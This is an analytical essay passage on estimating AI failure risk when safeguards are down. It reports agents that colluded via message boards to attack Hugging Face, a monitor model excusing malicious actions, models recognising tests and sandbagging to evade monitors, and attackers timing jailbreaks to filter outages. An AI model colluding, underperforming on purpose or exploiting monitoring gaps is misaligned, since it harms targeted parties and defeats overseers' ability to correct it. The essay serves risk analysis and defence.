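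OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 30,000 (the exact figure is not public), about 2.3 percent joined the attack. If the agents were independent trials with that chance of joining, we would expect about 12 out of any 533 to join. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90 percent of them (at least 480) joined.

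Part of the clustering among those 533 agents comes from how they reached the board, so they are not a random sample. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and many had a task that could not be solved as intended. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Thousands of copies of one model met the same kind of obstacle, and many responded in the same way.

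Contact between the agents then made the attack worse. When one agent posted a breakthrough, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose quickly from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even long-running agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. To get information for the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

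A shared cause alone doesn't change the expected number of failures, but agents that help and persuade one another can increase it. A developer that tested agents one at a time would miss this effect, however many it tested. It would need to test groups of agents that can interact, and count each group as one trial.

The agents' failures were still not perfectly correlated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Its refusal did little to protect Hugging Face, because hundreds of other agents carried on. When many copies can each cause the same harm, the developer needs nearly all of them to refuse.

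### What separation can restore

Developers can reduce these links, for example by staggering changes. If the mechanics on Flight 855 had worked on one engine per visit, the missing seals would probably have caused a single shutdown, like the earlier ones. An AI developer can give an update to 10 of its 1,000 copies and wait a day before updating the rest. If a day is long enough to reveal nine out of ten serious defects, the chance that an update with a serious defect reaches every copy falls tenfold. The delay does not help with a defect that takes a week to appear, or with one that the old version also has.

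Isolation limits how many agents can learn of one agent's discovery. If OpenAI had divided the 1,200 agents into 40 unconnected groups, a message could have reached at most 30 agents. After the attack, OpenAI began putting high-risk work behind two separate layers of network isolation, one around each agent's environment and one around the wider group of computers. If each layer fails in one run in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail in one run in 10,000. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, such as a service that both layers trust, both fail in about one run in 900. OpenAI has described the design but has not published a measured failure rate.

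Even perfectly isolated copies share the same training. According to METR, the agent that started the main message board did not know that other agents had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Agents had also used message boards in May and June. OpenAI wiped the messages on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the service that carried them, and resumed testing the next day. By 8 July, agents had invented a new way to leave messages. OpenAI notes that these agents' model had been in training while earlier agents were using the boards. A developer that splits identical agents into 40 groups should therefore not count them as 40 independent trials, because several groups may arrive at the same idea.

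Using different models could help avoid shared blind spots, especially in monitoring. METR's three investigators had six days on site and more than 1,000 very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, and one of its summaries left out that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate lying but could not rule it out. A monitor that excuses the same behaviour as the agent it watches has the same kind of blind spot as the three filters.

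Some evidence suggests that added safeguards can catch what the agents did not stop. OpenAI replayed parts of the incident with a second model reviewing risky actions, and in preliminary tests the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it reviewed. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Both results come from OpenAI's own review of an attack it had already studied. To estimate β, OpenAI would have to test the agents and monitors on failures that nobody had seen when the monitors were built, and count how often both went wrong together.

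## Check whether someone can cause the failure on purpose

The failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to what an adaptive adversary can do. An adaptive adversary is a person or system that can see or guess when a safeguard is missing, and can choose when and how to cause the failure. The eng​ines on Eastern Air Lines Flight 855 stopped by accident, but a person who wants an AI model's help with a weapon can spend time and money on making its safeguards fail.

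### More tries, at a better moment

Suppose one input in a million makes a model give a dangerous answer, and ordinary users try 1,000 inputs a day. The chance of at least one dangerous answer in a day is 1 − e^(−0.001), or 0.1 percent. If an attacker writes a program that tries a million inputs a day, about 12 a second, the chance rises to 1 − e^(−1), or 63 percent, even though the failure rate per input is the same. Cutting the window from a day to an hour would reduce the attacker's chance to 4 percent, but running the program 24 times as fast would bring it back to 63 percent.

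A program that guesses at random is also an unskilled attacker, because it learns nothing from refusals. If each refusal let an attacker rule out half of the remaining inputs, about 20 tries would be enough to find the one input in a million that causes the failure. Real refusals reveal far less, but an attacker who learns anything from them will need fewer tries than random guessing would take. Forecasts based on ordinary queries, such as the straight line that Jones and colleagues fit, don't account for this kind of search.

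The timing of an attack can matter even more than the number of tries. Suppose a misuse filter is down for one hour in a 30-day month, and one attacker makes a single attempt that month, which will succeed only if the filter is down. If the attacker picks the time at random, the chance of success is one in 720, or 0.14 percent. If there is a 10 percent chance that the attacker learns of the outage in time and waits for it, and the attacker otherwise picks a time at random, the chance of success becomes 0.1 + 0.9/720, or about 10.1 percent, which is 73 times as high.

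| Length of the outage | Attacker never learns of it | 1% chance of learning | 10% chance of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.14% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 minutes | 0.02% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

If failures happen at random times, shortening a safeguard's outage from an hour to ten minutes cuts the risk to a sixth. Shortening it hardly helps against an attacker who has a 10 percent chance of learning about the outage, provided that ten minutes is long enough for the attack. The developer would reduce that risk much more by keeping the outage secret.

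The number of attackers may also depend on the safeguard. People who wouldn't bother to test a working filter may try an attack once they hear it is off, so a developer that normally sees ten serious attempts an hour can't assume it will see only ten an hour without the filter.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether to give an attack a probability at all. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment, in which experts estimated the probabilities of terrorists' choices. The outside review the department requested, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), criticised statistical mistakes that had corrupted the results and models far more detailed than the data could support. The reviewers also objected that the assessment had failed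 to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries, according to an abstract in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*.

In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended using probabilities to assess the risk of terrorism. They calculated risk by multiplying the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by the harm it would do. They argued that every probability depends on what we currently know, and that in this respect a terrorist attack is not fundamentally different from an earthquake or a broken machine.

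Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that the formula leaves out how the attacker decides. In one of their examples, the attacker strikes only on a day when the chance of success is high enough. Suppose an attack has a 5 percent chance of success on the 29 days of a month when a filter is running, and a 90 percent chance on the one day when it is off. An attacker who picks a day at random has a 7.8 percent chance, the average over the month, but one who waits for the day the filter is off has a 90 percent chance.

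An estimate can also become wrong because an attacker learns of it. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail. The third attack then becomes the most likely. Similarly, a developer that publishes an exposure-window argument with the date and hour of the outage could make its own estimate wrong, because attackers could plan for that time.

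A long record of past attacks may not help either. Brown and Cox invent one with more than 2,000 attacks of two types.

| | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type B looks difficult in the totals only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who sees only the totals would therefore strengthen the defences against type A, and if that drives attackers to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double. The failed attempts in an AI developer's logs may likewise come mostly from amateurs, in which case a low success rate would reflect their lack of skill more than the strength of the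 safeguard.

Ezell and colleagues answered some of this by saying that intelligence analysts could consider what terrorists know when they estimate the chance of an attack. Brown and Cox thought this might be worse than useless if the attacker knows things the analysts do not, but they accepted that analysts can model what an attacker might find out, for instance with a decision tree. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether an expert's single figure can be good enough to act on than about probability theory.

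Neither position supports using the ordinary failure rate for an exposure window. Ezell and colleagues want a probability that reflects everything the defender knows, so a developer's estimate would have to reflect the fact that it has switched off its filter.

Brown and Cox recommend that a defender who can't justify a single probability consider a range of them and choose the action with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Suppose an attack during an outage would do 100 units of harm. The developer could limit that harm to five units by serving only trusted customers during the outage, which would cost one unit in lost business.

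| Chance of an attack | Expected loss, open to everyone | Expected loss, trusted customers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 0.14 | 1.01 |
| 100% | 100 | 6 |

Restricting access is slightly worse if the attacker's timing is random and much better if the attacker is waiting for an outage. But if the range of attack probabilities always includes certainty, the method may rule out almost every outage, including many that no attacker could have used. The developer needs evidence to narrow the range.

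Hedging does not always gain much. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between two targets and may investigate one first. Dividing the defences between the targets saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for concentrating them on the more likely target. If the attacker can't learn much by investigating, concentrating the defences is better.

### A risk without a number

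A developer might leave deliberate attacks out of the calculation, arguing that nobody can estimate how likely they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once took a similar position. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the commission to study what a terrorist attack could do to a planned store for spent nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California. The commission refused, partly because it thought the analysis would be meaningless if nobody could determine the risk of an attack.

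In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Thomas (2006) rejected that reasoning for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. He found that the commission could study how attackers might strike, where the store was vulnerable and what radioactive material could escape without a numeric probability of attack. He found no law that let it dismiss a risk by labelling it "unquantifiable". The commission had also begun a "top to bottom" review of security against the same threat it was calling remote and speculative.

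The group had argued that the store would be a prime target and would make an attack on the whole plant more likely. The court faulted the commission for dismissing the possibility of an attack without addressing this argument. Running an AI system without a safeguard raises the same concern, because that decision may change the probability of an attack.

The ruling was about environmental law, which requires agencies to study the effects of their decisions but does not tell them what to decide. The court agreed with the commission that the law does not require a worst-case analysis. The commission then wrote a supplementary assessment, and the court denied the group's challenge to it (Thomas, 2011, *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC*).

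The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, disagreed with the 2006 ruling. In a case described in Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009), New Jersey wanted the commission to consider a terrorist airstrike before it relicensed the Oyster Creek nuclear plant for 20 years. The Third Circuit decided that the commission did not have to. The Ninth Circuit kept its own rule. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), it applied the rule to a US Navy site in San Diego and found that the Navy had considered the risk properly.

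None of these cases binds an AI developer, but leaving an unknown probability out of a risk calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. The Ninth Circuit was right that there is an alternative. The developer can describe who might want the safeguard to fail, what they could get and how long they would need.

### When a short window still protects

The security researcher Bruce Schneier used the term "window of exposure" for the period when attackers can exploit a flaw in a program. The risk is low while few people know about the flaw, rises as the news spreads and somebody builds a tool that makes the attack easy, and falls as users install a fix. A constant failure rate can't describe this risk because it changes greatly within one window.

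A short window can still protect a system if attackers do not learn of it in time, or if they need longer than the window lasts. For a determined attacker:

chance of success = chance of learning of the window in time × chance of finishing before it closes

The second factor depends on how fast attackers work, and AI is making them faster. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network as its hardest hacking test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50; the median took about 15 hours and cost $168. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

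Going by those 12 runs, a similar network exposed for four hours would have been safe, and one exposed for 15 hours would have had about an even chance. But an attacker can run many copies of a model at once. If one run in 12 finishes within five and a half hours, 20 simultaneous runs have an 82 percent chance of at least one finishing that fast, for about $1,000. One fast run out of 12 is weak evidence for that rate, so the true chance could be much higher or lower.

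The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that there were no human defenders and that the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. But AISI considers the results a lower bound on what these models can do, and it had not expected any model released in 2026 to pass. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date, and a developer's estimate of how long attackers need will become outdated just as quickly.

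Attackers can also do much of their work in advance. If an attack takes seven hours but only the last ten minutes require the filter to be off, an attacker who knows the date needs only a ten-minute window. The developer should compare the length of the window with the time needed for the part of the attack that nobody can prepare beforehand. Regular windows also add up, since an hour without the filter every night gives an attacker seven hours a week, and the attacker can continue each night from where the last attempt stopped.

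Keeping the window secret helps less if attackers can detect it themselves. Someone who tests the filter every ten minutes with a request it normally blocks will notice an outage within ten minutes. In a one-hour window, that leaves at least 50 minutes for the attack. The developer could make this harder by refusing such requests in some other way during the outage, or by suspending accounts that keep sending them.

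### How long AI safeguards hold

An AI model usually has several safeguards against misuse, including training to refuse dangerous requests and separate filters that check requests and answers. A jailbreak is an input that gets past them, and a universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests of the same kind. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

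Finding jailbreaks was getting harder, at least for some models. The time experts needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of AISI's team of test attackers, reports that it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. It attributes the increase to the developers' engineering work, since a model's general ability was only weakly related to how well it resisted jailbreaks. For other kinds of harmful request, finding a jailbreak could still take as little as 10 minutes.

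The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the same team had got the newest version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. The seven-hour result was on a different subject, so the shorter time does not show that safeguards had weakened.

The experts needed six or seven hours to find a jailbreak, but using it afterwards may take only seconds. Someone who found one last week, or got it from someone else, can use it as soon as the window opens. So it doesn't follow from these times that either model could safely run for an hour with one filter fewer. The times apply to an exposure window only if attackers have to start searching inside it, for example because the developer has just released a new model that old jailbreaks do not work on.

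Another measure is the cost of finding a jailbreak. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four leading models, all using techniques already public. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they put the cost of finding one above $14,200.

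The results also show that the failure rate depends heavily on who is trying to cause the failure. On Grok 4.5, random search found 63 universal jailbreaks and expert-guided search found 385. If each attack counts at most once, 6 percent of the random attacks worked and 77 percent of the expert ones did. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2 percent and 46 percent worked. A developer that tested its safeguards only against random attacks would have underestimated an expert's success rate by a factor of 12 on Grok 4.5 and 26 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

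For the two models that resisted every attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the share of random attacks that would work. That bound does not cover techniques nobody had published. An attacker may not need them, because someone refused by one company's model can take the same request to another's. This limits the extra harm from a brief safeguard outage at the company with better safeguards, if the other company's model can help just as much. If it can't, attackers still have a reason to wait for the outage.

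OpenAI has published refusal rates for its own set of cyber jailbreak tests. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59 percent. These figures do not include the separate filters, so they are relevant to a window in which the filters are down. If each attempt had the same chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker's chances would grow like this:

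| Attempts | Chance of at least one answer, GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance of at least one answer, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 79% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 59% |

Real attempts are not independent, and a model that has refused a request twice may well refuse it eight more times. Even so, blocking an account after three attempts helps much more than shortening the outage from an hour to half an hour, because an attacker can easily make ten attempts in half an hour. Attackers can open new accounts, so the developer also has to recognise when several accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI has made Astra more cautious with accounts it considers risky and has made its safeguards better at connecting separate conversations.

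Developers can also search for jailbreaks before anyone else does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* describes an automatic search for universal jailbreaks in that model. The search used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor, and OpenAI planned to continue it while the model was in use. A search on this scale is better evidence about what attackers could do than any amount of ordinary traffic, but how much finding no jailbreaks shows depends on whether the program tries the kinds of attack a person would think of.

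### Models that can recognise a test

The adversary may also be the AI system itself. An AI agent that wanted to do something its developer had forbidden would have a reason to wait until its monitor was off. It could find out about an outage on its own if it can read the logs or settings of the computer it works on.

Such a system would also make its measured failure rate less reliable. Engineers can rely on engine tests because an engine runs the same way on a test stand as in the air, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness (signs that a model knows it is being tested) had risen from 2 percent to 20.6 percent in one training run.

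The distortion in the measured failure rate depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises 20.6 percent of them and always behaves well in those. If the recognised tests are a random selection, the measured failure rate is 79.4 percent of the true one, and the developer can correct it by dividing by 0.794. But the dangerous tests may be the easiest to recognise, because a convenient chance to steal a password looks staged. If the model recognises every test in which it would otherwise have failed, the developer will see no failures, while the true rate could be anything up to 20.6 percent.

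That calculation assumes the worst about the model's motives, and measuring the model's awareness of tests doesn't show that this assumption is true. A model can notice that it is in a test and still behave as it would elsewhere. AISI found that models up to October 2025 could sometimes do worse in tests on purpose when researchers prompted them to, but had no evidence that any model tried this unprompted.

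Models have since become better at hiding deliberate underperformance. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without detection when researchers pushed it to evade its monitors. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that Astra can do this but not whether it is inclined to. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in its other tests. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model that could recognise those tests would also do well in them.

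Agents can also find out a lot about where they are running. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment with an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to reveal nothing about its surroundings. Despite initial precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent with that ability could probably tell many tests from real work, although the researchers did not examine whether it would then behave differently.

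A developer could look for such a difference by staging outages. It would let the model see that its monitor was off but keep a hidden second monitor recording. If the model behaved well in 100 staged outages, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its chance of misbehaving at 3 percent per outage. That bound would hold only if the model couldn't tell a staged outage from a real one. The developer could test this by asking the model to guess which outages were staged. Accurate guesses would show that the bound was worthless. Wrong guesses would be weaker evidence that the model couldn't tell the difference, because it could guess wrong on purpose to hide that ability.

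## Allow for a rate that is unknown or wrongly argued

A developer that can't tell whether its model behaves the same way in staged and real outages has at least two candidate failure rates and doesn't know which is right. Engineers distinguish this kind of ignorance from chance. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the person modelling the system sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. If an engine's failure rate is known, the uncertainty about when it will stop is aleatory. Uncertainty about whether a new engine's rate is one failure in 100,000 hours or one in 10,000 is epistemic, because more running time would help settle it.

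Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. In their example, the wind on a building is random, but engineers estimate its long-term pattern from past records, so their model of the randomness is itself uncertain. The formula 1 − e^(−λt) gives the chance of a failure for a known failure rate λ, but it doesn't account for doubt about λ.

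### The same first year, a different future

Suppose an expert puts the chance that an AI system causes a disaster in its first year at 5 percent. The expert might mean that the system's risk is 5 percent every year, or that there is a 10 percent chance its risk is 50 percent a year and a 90 percent chance its risk is zero. Both views give 5 percent for the first year.

| Time running | 5% every year | 10% chance of a bad system |
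|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1 year | 5% | 5% |
| 2 years | 9.8% | 7.5% |
| 5 years | 23% | 9.7% |
| 10 years | 40% | 10% |
| 60 years | 95% | 10% |

On the second view, the total risk can never exceed 10 percent, and each clean year makes it less likely that the system is bad. After one year without a disaster, the chance that the system is bad falls from 10 to 5.3 percent, and the risk for the next year is 2.6 percent. After five clean years, the risk for the next year is 0.17 percent, while on the first view it is still 5 percent. But clean years are not evidence that the system is safe if a bad system would behave well until it had a better opportunity.

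A developer willing to accept a total risk of 12 percent would have to shut the system down after about two and a half years on the first view. On the second view, the developer would never have to shut it down, because the lifetime risk is 10 percent. A test before launch that catches nine bad systems in ten would cut that lifetime risk to about 1 percent, but it would not lower the risk on the first view, where there is no bad type to catch.

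A short window can also be more dangerous than it looks when the rate is unknown. A developer that divides the annual figure by 12 gets a risk of 0.42 percent for a month without a safeguard, while the second view gives 0.56 percent. The difference can be far larger if the danger is present as soon as the system is switched on.

If a system is bad, all its copies also share the fault. If ten copies run for a year, the chance of at least one failure is 40 percent on the first view and only 10 percent on the second, but if the system is bad, the ten copies would have five failures on average.

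Risk that comes from ignorance can still accumulate. Suppose 1 percent of all possible questions make an otherwise harmless model fail, and nobody knows which ones. This uncertainty is epistemic, since tests could reveal some of the dangerous questions. Yet if the model is asked 100 different questions chosen at random, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will make it fail. If the same question always gets the same answer, asking one randomly chosen question 100 times leaves the risk at 1 percent. Compounding the annual or per-question risk is correct when failures are independent, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

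### Ask about more than one period

Few people have any intuition for a risk per second. It may be easier to estimate the chance that a system will become dangerous at any point while it runs. This also avoids compounding an annual figure that was never meant to be compounded, which could inflate an estimate of 10 percent for the system's whole life to 95 percent.

But a lifetime figure leaves out timing, which an exposure-window argument needs. Many systems might become dangerous eventually, but only after running for longer than anyone would use them. A developer may also want to run a possibly dangerous system for a limited time. And if most of the risk lies far in the future, people have time to prepare for it.

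The developer can keep both advantages by asking for estimates over two periods. An expert who says 5 percent for one year and 40 percent for ten is assuming a roughly constant rate, whereas one who says 5 percent and 10 percent is mostly unsure which kind of system it is. The developer should also specify how many copies will run and what counts as a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that a single probability of human extinction can be informative if its time horizon, deployment assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear.

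### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful estimate of the rate may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, this possibility can matter more than the estimate itself. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

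P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report supplies only this number, because its conclusion depends on its own reasoning being right. Suppose a report claims a risk of one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and a wrong argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is now one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

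A one in 1,000 chance of a mistake is not a pessimistic guess. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, where an arithmetic error can kill a patient, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a dose error.

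"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible mistakes in an argument into failures of theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general knowledge behind the argument, and the model applies it to the case. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, physicists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Similarly, an AI developer that extends a straight line from 1,000 test queries to a billion requests can do the arithmetic correctly and still be wrong to assume that the line stays straight.

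Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Its argument had about 30 steps and relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the stars. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 million times that limit.

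After the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Anyone able to check the record lives on a planet that survived, so survival alone is weak evidence that such disasters are rare. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, at less than 10⁻¹² per year. Teruji Thomas has since argued, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), that histories nobody could have observed do not bias risk estimates in this way. Whoever is right, some careful researchers got a step wrong in an argument about the end of the world.

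### What a shorter window can't fix

Suppose an AI developer claims that an hour without its misuse filter carries a one-in-10-million risk of serious harm. The developer also thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the argument for this figure is flawed, and a 1 percent chance of harm if it is. The total risk is then about one in 10,000. The table compares ways to reduce this risk.

| Change | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Total |
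|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁷ | 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁴ |
| Cut to 6 minutes, harm depends on time | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 0.1% | 10⁻⁵ |
| Cut to 6 minutes, harm does not depend on time | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | 1% | 10⁻⁴ |
| Add a check that catches 9 flaws in 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% | 1% | 10⁻⁵ |

A shorter window helps if the model gives harmful answers more often than the tests suggested, but it hardly helps if the developer overlooked an attacker who has a jailbreak ready and needs only a few seconds. In that case, having an outsider check the argument reduces the risk far more than restoring the filter sooner.

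A second argument can serve the same purpose, provided it doesn't share the first one's flaw. Some people worried that the Large Hadron Collider might produce black holes. Physicists argued that any such black hole would decay at once. If it didn't, it should keep its electric charge, and any danger would already have been apparent from similar black holes created by cosmic rays. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

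Each argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, independently of the others, the chance that all three are flawed is one in 10¹². That is a large improvement on a single argument, but it is not enough to justify a much smaller probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the analysis, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. To defend such a figure, he would have to show that disaster was almost impossible even if all three arguments were wrong.

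### Are the added numbers only guesses?

Ord and colleagues accept that P(not A) and P(X | not A) can't be known accurately, but argue that crude values are enough to change how we see the risk. This is their reply to the obvious objection that the correction replaces a calculation with two guesses. If each probability lies between one in 100 and one in 10,000, a claimed risk of 10⁻⁹ becomes a risk between 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁴, so even the lowest total is 11 times the claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that people managing risks often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice.

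This reply defeats the claim of one in a billion, but it doesn't establish a rate of one in a million. The range covers four orders of magnitude and includes the helicopter target of 5 × 10⁻⁸, so whether a developer meets that target could depend on its guesses.

Working backwards from an acceptable level of risk makes the guesses easier to challenge. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues calculated that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the probability of disaster must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument. A developer with a target risk of one in a million and a 1 percent chance of a flaw in its safety argument would have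 to show that the risk would be no more than one in 10,000 even if its tests were misleading.

The added uncertainty could lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but when the claimed probability is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. This doesn't mean the formula rules out every action. Dropping a pencil could conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. Ord and his co-authors also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and we should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate still rises to about one in 10 million.

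The correction barely changes the nine-second rule for helicopters. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument behind the rule is wrong and that, if it is wrong, engines fail ten times as often as regulators think. The risk per take-off rises from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 5.045 × 10⁻⁸, less than 1 percent. Regulators can rule out much higher failure rates because they have long records of engines in use. The correction is large for a new AI model because there is no such record to limit how high the failure rate could be if the argument is wrong.

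### When more evidence may not bring agreement

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay posted on LessWrong in early 2026, argues that for catastrophes without precedent, more evidence may not reduce disagreement about an unknown rate the way it normally would. It calls a probability canonical if reasonable scientific frameworks reach a similar value from the available evidence. The chance of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although nobody has seen one, because routine observations of orbits lead every framework towards the same estimate.

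Two theories about AI may predict the same events up to today and disagree only about what follows. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a theory after new evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two theories predicted that evidence. If both predicted it equally well, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, so someone who gave a theory a 20 percent chance still does, as does someone who gave it 1 percent.

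The same evidence can even move people's estimates of the risk in opposite directions. If a new model finds many unknown flaws in software, one person may raise their estimate because they conclude that AI is escaping human control, while another may lower theirs because they expect the discovery to frighten governments into regulating. A vague definition of the disaster makes such disagreements worse. No finite period of observation can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might still recover later.

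The weak point is the assumption that rival theories fit the record equally well. The essay suggests that a thousand years of safe AI might not settle the matter, but that depends on the theory of danger. If a theory predicts a 50 percent chance of disaster each year, every year without a disaster halves its odds against a theory of perfect safety. After five such years, its odds have fallen 32-fold. If a theory predicts disaster only once AI reaches some higher level of ability, its odds stay the same until then. People can also learn a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics without seeing a catastrophe, much as astronomers could predict the effect of an impact that had not yet happened on any planet.

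The essay's remedy is useful for exposure windows even if the essay is too pessimistic. Under this remedy, rivals agree in advance on an observable event that would have to come before the disaster, and on which way that event should move their estimates. For example, before a developer switches off a filter, its optimists and pessimists could agree to give the unfiltered model 10,000 requests that the filter had blocked, in a closed test, and to cancel the outage if more than three produced usable harmful answers. This would settle what to do about the outage, even though they might still disagree about the end of the world.

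### Decide without a single probability

*Dark Speculation* (2025) gives another reason why probabilities are harder to assign in AI than in medicine. Regulators of new drugs largely know which harms to look for, while many harms from advanced AI may be ones nobody has imagined. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a policy brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) therefore recommends tools that keep ignorance separate from chance.

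His example is a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so our Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, the probability is 1/3.

Lohn writes such a judgment as a triplet, [C, N, I]. C is the certainty that the catastrophe will happen, N the certainty that it won't, and I the remaining ignorance. The three add up to 1, so

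Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

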